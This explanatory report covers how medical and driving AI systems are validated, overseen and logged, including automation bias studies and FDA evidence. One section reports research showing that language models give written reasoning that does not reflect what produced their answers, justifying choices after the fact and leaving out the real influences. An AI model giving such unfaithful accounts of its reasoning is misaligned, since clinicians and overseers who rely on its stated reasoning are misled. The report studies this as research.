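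Reader studies include clinicians, but in artificial conditions. Participants know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers, and the cases usually include far more cancers than a screening programme would see. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one such study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Specificity in the Swedish screening trial was 98.5%, so the unaided readers in the study raised about 15 times as many false alarms per healthy woman as the trial did. The guidance also reports that AI systems beat radiologists in reader studies, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 against 0.81, but did about as well as radiologists when researchers compared them using the original readings from routine screening. The routine readings are the better guide to what a hospital can expect.

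### IDx-DR: a trial and a hospital

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first medical AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the retinal photographs that the system analysed, after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took separate images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The developers locked the software before the trial began.

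Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% interval of 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity was 90.7%. The targets were 85% and 82.5%. Another 40 people had no completed reference grading, so the researchers recalculated the results as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. This is a good way to handle partial verification when few diagnoses are missing, because it shows how far the missing diagnoses could lower the results.

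An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the reference standard. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease not visible in them could not count as a miss.

Field results have been more mixed. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain images for 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% of the people with a reference grading in the trial. Conditions were stricter than in the trial, since the German staff used no drops to widen the pupils and could not retake a rejected image. Practice also mattered,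 as one medical student's share of unusable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

Among the patients with a result, IDx-DR gave the same grade as an ophthalmologist's eye examination in 54.2% of cases, a more severe grade in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%. Choosing one of four grades is harder than answering the trial's yes-or-no question, so these figures are not directly comparable with the trial's. An eye examination is also a weaker reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the trial's grading scale. Some of the apparent overestimates may therefore have been real disease. But when ophthalmologists graded the same photographs as IDx-DR, the software still gave the more severe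 grade in 43.6% of cases, which suggests that it does overestimate. Overestimates lead to unnecessary referrals more often than to missed disease.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often cannot tell that it has begun. Epic, a US company, sells hospital records software that includes a model for predicting sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model issued alerts for 18% of patients, but about one alert in eight was right, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

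The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the reference standard. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition but argued that this definition was not clinically meaningful.

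In a later test of 77,000 adults, the model's performance depended on when its scores were recorded. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model had an AUC of 0.87 when researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, little better than guessing, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful. Doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model was probably detecting their suspicions, an example of shortcut learning.

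Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. When the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is strong evidence that Epic largely fixed the fault the earlier tests found, but more than 100 organisations still used the original version as of August 2025.

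Results from one hospital do not transfer directly to another. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. Even with a threshold suited to each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The reference standard also included a form of partial verification. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received both antibiotics and a culture. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, the patient counted as not having sepsis and the model as correct. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then helped confirm it. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals installed the new version, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

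### The Swedish mammography trial

In the AI group of the Swedish trial, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

Gommers and colleagues mainly tested whether this arrangement would miss more cancers. They decided in advance that it would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The arrangement therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers reported this comparison only descriptively.

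Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 in the group without AI. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group for further tests, so roughly a quarter of the recalled women in each group had cancer.

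The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The final figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but the rates of interval cancer differed by only 0.2. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the tumours might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two groups.

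The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not verify a system, such as Vara's, that clears mammograms with no human reading them.

### When experts disagree

A biopsy provides a tissue sample, but a pathologist has to interpret it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspected melanomas from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed in 53.5% of cases, and at least five agreed in 90.9%. They had the most trouble with the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive, agreeing unanimously on only 10.

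The panel disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists in 14.9% of cases. An AI system that matched the panel every time would score 100% against the panel's diagnoses and about 85% against the hospitals'. A developer could report either figure, so a validator needs to know which diagnoses were the reference standard to interpret it.

Researchers often use a panel's majority vote because it cancels out some individual mistakes. In the melanoma study, 72 cases had no majority. Leaving such cases out makes the test easier than clinical practice, so reporting the system's results on them separately is more informative. A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel share, and shared mistakes are a particular risk when the experts see only the image the AI system saw.

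The grading rules can change the result even when the graders and the images stay the same. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another.

Later outcomes depend less on opinion, but researchers have to decide how long to wait. The British mammography study followed women for 39 months, much longer than the Swedish trial did. Longer follow-up finds more of the slow-growing cancers that screening missed, but it also picks up some that began after the mammogram. The difference in follow-up probably explains part of why sensitivity was 43.7% for the first British reader and 73.8% for standard reading in Sweden, although the Swedish figure also benefited from a second reader.

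Treatment can also change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it causes organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and researchers will count a useful alert as a false alarm. They can avoid this problem by comparing outcomes such as deaths between randomised groups, which does not require deciding which alerts were right.

### Evidence behind authorised devices

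Few of the AI devices on the market have evidence as good as the Swedish trial's. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. According to the documents, 55.9% of the devices had a clinical performance study and 24.1% had none. The documents were unclear about the rest. Of the 505 studies, 38.2% were retrospective, 8.1% prospective without random assignment and 2.4% randomised. The documents did not give the design of the other half. Only 36.2% of the devices with a study had a published figure for sensitivity.

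Tests of how people use the devices are rarer still. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) found that manufacturers had tested only 8% of 717 radiology devices with a human operator, although clinicians normally use such devices alongside their own judgement. Only 5% had been tested prospectively.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found trials through links in FDA summaries and searched for publications by device and manufacturer name. These searches can miss a trial that began after authorisation or a paper that uses a different product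 name. The FDA may also have seen evidence that is not public, since companies may submit data that never appear in the summaries.

European regulators require clinical evidence but do not publish it, so outsiders must rely on journals. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of 173 certified radiology products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But only 31% had evidence that went beyond accuracy to effects on clinicians' decisions, patients or costs, and 55% of the newer studies had some connection to the vendor.

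It is less certain whether weak evidence leads to more faulty devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 7.8% of the devices whose documents stated that no clinical study had been done, and for 2.6% of those with one. Hardware may account for part of this gap, since the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with its own hardware had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

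## Whether clinicians, drivers and patients can check a single output

US law assumes that doctors can sometimes check a system's advice about an individual patient. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The exemption has four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for developers. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

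The first condition means that every mammography system counts as a device, whatever explanation its developer provides, and so does IDx-DR. The exemption mostly covers software that works from medical records and published research. In the version of the guidance issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers of such software give clinicians:

- the intended use, including which professionals and which patients the software is for;
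- the information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. The first three items mostly help a clinician judge whether the software is generally reliable for patients like theirs, and only the last concerns the individual output.

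How much a clinician can do with this information depends on the kind of software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines. It shows which of the patient's details met which criteria, so a doctor can open the guideline and repeat the matching. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA treats that program as a device because its developer did not properly disclose the inputs, the mix of patients in the data or the main variables behind each recommendation. Full disclosure would let a doctor catch a wrong input or notice that the patient was unlike those in the training data, but the doctor still could not repeat the model's calculation.

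The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions as a medical device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests can avoid regulation, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined the line between urgent and non-urgent decisions.

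### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The exemption assumes that a clinician with enough time and information will notice bad advice. Several experiments have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In the best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

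| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. A reader who chose a neighbouring category also counted as wrong, so these figures do not mean that radiologists would miss most cancers in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that no real AI system produced the suggestions, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice.

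In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from AI errors, and Dratsch and colleagues found that it does not.

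Chatbots allow a different test because they give advice in fluent prose and doctors can choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

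Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. This 14.4-point difference is across all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 29 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without its advice.

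*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested whether cues about reliability could reduce the harm from wrong recommendations. It gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers had rated each recommendation, and the traffic light showed their average rating. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

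This result is useful, but the traffic light showed physicians where to look, so other models did much of the checking. Models may also detect an error that a researcher inserted on purpose more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three raters made the same mistake as the chatbot, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

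Clinicians can also judge the case before they see any advice, and compare the answers afterwards. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simple version of this. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI system's answer, decides.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on data from earlier experiments, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the ten datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and false headlines. For each case, the researchers calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

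Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI system. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI system are both right. In the second, the AI system is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the AI system. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI system 85%, the terms are 63.8%, 8.4% and 15.9%. They add up to 88%, which is higher than the accuracy of a person or the AI system alone.

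But the errors are not independent, because cases that mislead an AI system, such as an unusual-looking mole, often mislead people as well. When the first person was right and the AI system was wrong, tiebreakers rejected the AI system's answer only 47% of the time. The table shows the same example with the rates that Berger and colleagues measured.

| First person | AI system | Share of cases | Final answer right, with AI advice | Final answer right, with a tiebreaker (independent errors) | Final answer right, with a tiebreaker (measured rates) |
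|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 34% | 75% | 71% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All cases** | | **100%** | **80%** | **88%** | **84%** |

At the measured rates, the tiebreaker procedure is about 4 percentage points more accurate than advice, close to the difference that Berger and colleagues found, but slightly less accurate than the AI system alone, which was right 85% of the time. The procedure does better than advice because people are reluctant to change their minds. People who had already reached a wrong answer adopted the AI system's correct one only 34% of the time, while a fresh tiebreaker agreed with it 71% of the time.

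Timing may partly explain why this finding differs from the experiments on automation bias, in which people followed AI advice too readily. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the AI system's suggestion along with the image, whereas the 34% figure describes people whose own judgement already differed from the AI system's. People who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad.

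The procedure is therefore better at getting right answers on average than at catching the AI system's mistakes. When the AI system was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, and 17 points less often than people working alone. A hospital that mainly wants protection against rare AI errors might prefer to keep the first clinician's judgement. The procedure also takes more staff time, since someone has to judge every case without help and a second person has to settle between 22% and 49% of them. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second role to senior specialists, who would then see only the disputed cases.

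### Whether explanations help

Developers often respond to automation bias by adding an explanation, hoping that a clinician will notice a bad reason. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that it does not matter much whether the explanation describes the system's reasoning. If a program warns that two drugs interact and links to the line in the drug's label, a doctor can confirm the warning in seconds. If a program highlights part of a mammogram, the radiologist still has to decide whether that part contains cancer, which is the same task as before. Fok and Weld think most tasks are closer to the mammogram, so no type of explanation will help much with them.

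In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases with AI predictions. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model had relied on. Accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' unaided baseline when they saw a normal model's predictions with heat maps. It fell 11.3 points when the researchers had deliberately biased the model, and the heat maps did not prevent the fall.

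The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations of the biased models plainly showed that a model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the model despite this evidence.

A heat map may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was too small to distinguish from chance.

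Other studies have found benefits from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the gain did not depend on their experience. Skin lesions may suit explanations better than brain scans do, because a dermatologist can look at a mole and check a statement that its border is irregular. But in one of the skin cancer datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, adding explanations to predictions made no improvement.

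In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

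Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 80% of the cases right instead of 75%, which is one extra case out of 20. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

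Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw a plain diagnosis. The reasoning therefore did not help them reject errors. They were more likely to accept correct diagnoses, even ones that came with faulty reasoning, which they followed 94.0% of the time. The clearest finding is that radiologists who saw a ranked list of five options followed a wrong first choice between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time, perhaps because a long list looks complete.

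*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also casts doubt on whether step-by-step reasoning protects physicians from a chatbot's biased responses. Less experienced physicians did better with the chatbot's suggestions, but biased responses removed much of the gain, and adding the reasoning did not restore it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin diseases. AI advice raised the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was right by 21.5 percentage points. Of the four formats tested, written explanations from a language model produced the smallest gain and a plain prediction the largest, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. The researchers attribute this to expertise, but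 a simpler explanation may be that the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so there were very few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

Showing people the underlying evidence looks more promising than explaining the model's reasoning to them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without special expertise to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and they rated these documents the most useful source of information both when the verdict was right and when it was wrong. They opened the documents less often when the system also supplied a written explanation, but went back to them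 when the explanation seemed weak. A fluent explanation can therefore discourage the checking that would reveal an error. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim, but a clinician with a full waiting room may not have that much time or such easy access to the evidence.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause of an output

Language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and an accurate record would be more useful to a validator than a heat map. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A chain of thought can be medically correct but unfaithful, just as a student can guess an answer and then write a good justification for it.

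*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the main evidence. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. For example, if the correct option in every sample question was (A), the model tended to choose (A) for the next question and give other reasons for the choice. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found similar after-the-fact justification with ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

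In a 2026 clinical test, Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from the model's reasoning and recorded whether its prediction changed. Only about 10% of the steps changed the prediction when removed alone, and removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it harmed it. This suggests that much of the reasoning has little effect on the prediction, though the method probably underestimates how much of it the model uses, because when two steps each support the same conclusion, removing either one may change nothing even though removing both would.

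A model can give a correct answer without relying on the reasoning it states. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions from the US medical licensing examination and found that correct answers often depended less on the stated reasoning than incorrect ones did. The models may have already known the answers to easy questions and not needed the reasoning. That would be harmless in an examination but could matter in a clinic. The researchers compare it to a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in an elderly patient usually means delirium, and who does well until a patient's confusion has another cause that shows up only on a heart tracing. The paper also found that models can agree on an answer but reason quite differently.

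Researchers still dispute how to measure faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical side, but it cites a rebuttal arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint that affected the answer. A short written account has to leave something out, so an omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a stated step that can be removed or reversed without changing the answer.

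Driving models have begun to write out their reasoning too. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, writes a short reason, such as slowing for a cyclist, along with the path it plans for the car. During training, Nvidia rewarded the model when the reason and the path agreed. Agreement makes the text easier to follow, but it does not show that the reason caused the path, since a model could plan the path first and then write a reason to match. Engineers can test this by changing the sentence about the cyclist and checking whether the planned path changes, but nobody in the car can do so while it is moving.

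A clinician is probably safest treating written reasoning as a list of claims about the patient. If the text mentions a shadow in the left lung or a low potassium level, the clinician can check the scan or the blood test. These checks can expose an error whether or not the reasoning is faithful, but they cannot reveal an influence that the text leaves out, such as the type of scanner or the order of the options in the prompt.

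### Drivers and remote operators

Many cars now have driver-assistance systems that steer and brake but, unlike the driverless cars discussed so far, require the driver to keep watching. These drivers can see the road, so they do not need an explanation to judge what the car is doing, but they have difficulty doing so in the time available.

Suppose a driver is supervising such a car at 80 kilometres an hour when the pale object from the first section appears 100 metres ahead. The car travels 22 metres a second and will reach the object in 4.5 seconds. Stopping on a dry road takes about 69 metres, with 33 metres covered during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time and 35 or 36 metres during hard braking. That leaves about 31 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the driver to recognise the object, notice that the car is not slowing and decide that it should. At 110 kilometres an hour, stopping takes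 more than 110 metres, so the driver could not stop in time even if they began reacting as soon as the object appeared.

Supervising a driving system leaves less time to react than ordinary driving does, because the driver has to wait to see whether the system will brake. If the driver waits for proof of a mistake, it may be too late to correct it. Always braking first avoids the delay, but then the driver is not really using the system.

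Mistakes are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. If a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, a driver who averages 40 miles an hour will watch 250 hours of good driving for each error. In the mammography experiment, the suggestions were wrong for about one in every three or four images after the first ten, and the radiologists still accepted many of the wrong ones. The FDA's reason for excluding urgent medical decisions from its exemption applies even more strongly to a driver who has a second and a half to react.

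Some more advanced systems let the driver look away until the car requests help. Under the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. This is much more realistic than expecting constant attention, but it works only for problems that the system detects. If the software classifies a bag with a brick in it as an empty bag, it will not request help, and the driver will get no warning before the car hits the brick.

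Robotaxis have no driver, but companies employ remote operators who can look through a car's cameras and answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed. This works best when the car has stopped, because the operator has time to study the scene. It helps little with an object the car will reach in four seconds, because sending the images and returning the answer takes time. Operators also make mistakes. In one case, an operator gave a wrong answer and a Waymo then passed a stopped school bus.

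The research on human judgement suggests an easy way to make an operator's check more independent, which is to have the operator describe the scene before seeing the software's answer. If the car instead asks the operator to confirm that the road is clear, the question already contains that answer. Describing the scene would take extra seconds, which again limits this method to cars that can wait.

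### Patients

The FDA's exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. Such software is still a medical device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance again deals only with tools for professionals, while many patients now ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

Xu and colleagues tested how well people without medical training can judge AI advice about skin lesions. They showed each of 623 participants 12 photographs and asked whether each lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

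| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest gains and the largest losses. They made people more likely to follow the AI system without helping them tell when it was wrong. When the AI system was right, low-quality written explanations also led to more trust than low-quality heat maps or similar images. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts respond differently because they can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas people with less experience may treat it as another reason to believe the answer.

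Participants with written explanations still had the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain prediction, because the AI system was usually right. A written explanation added 4.8 points relative to the plain prediction when the system was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. At 83% accuracy, that is an average gain of 2.9 points. If the system were right less than about 58% of the time, the explanation would lower the average gain. A patient who follows such a system may do well on average, but only because of its general reliability, which the patient cannot measure.

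More participants followed the AI system throughout when they saw its answer before making their own judgement. Among physicians with written explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points, but the increase among the public could be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the experiment does not show that judging first leads to better diagnoses.

Patients can usually check the facts that went into an output better than they can check the output itself. They may notice that a record gives the wrong age, leaves out a medicine or belongs to someone else. They can also ask for another reading by someone who has not seen the first result. The woman with the clear mammogram cannot tell from her letter whether the system overlooked a tumour. But if she finds a lump a month later, a doctor can examine the lump, which is evidence the system did not have.

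## What audit logs record and what they can prove

If the lump turns out to be cancer, the woman and her doctor will want to know what the AI system did with her mammogram. Crash investigators would want to know what the automated system did in a car that hit a bag with a brick inside. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, notes that when nobody is driving, the automated system may be the only source of information about a crash. In both cases, the answer depends on what the system recorded at the time.

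### One log entry for a car and one for a scan

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know what went into the model, which model it was, how the operator had set it up, what came out and what people did next. The table gives a sample entry for each case, with invented values.

| Field | Decision whether to brake | Reading of a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 17:02:08.300 | 3 November 2026, 09:14:27 |
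| Input | Camera, radar and laser-scanner data from the previous two seconds, stored in full | Archive numbers of the four images, and a hash of each |
| Sensor state | All sensors working; dim light in the front camera | Model of X-ray machine; last calibrated on 1 November |
| Model and software | Release 14.2; hash of the model file | Release 3.1; hash of the model file |
| Settings | Brake if the score for a solid object is 0.10 or higher | Flag if the score is 0.10 or higher |
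| Output | Plastic bag 60 metres ahead; no braking | Clear |
| Confidence | Bag 0.91, solid object 0.06 | Cancer score 0.03 |
| Human action | None; no driver in the car | Radiologist opened the images at 10:02, saw the score at 10:03 and agreed |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and designers choose the calculation so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. If the log holds the hash of the mammogram that the model read, an auditor can compare it with the hash of a mammogram produced later to check whether they are the same image. But nobody can rebuild an image from its hash, so a hash alone is of little use for a camera frame that the car has deleted.

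The settings matter as much as the model, because the same model would have flagged the same mammogram with a threshold of 0.02. The times of the radiologist's actions are also useful, because they show whether the radiologist had a chance to judge the images before seeing the score.

### Sequence, replay and counting

The simplest use of a log is to establish the order of events. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, driving records can help show whether the system or a person was in control, and whether the system followed the correct procedure when it had to stop. Getting the order right depends on accurate clocks. At 80 kilometres an hour, a difference of 0.2 seconds between the camera's clock and the brakes' clock misplaces the car by more than 4 metres.

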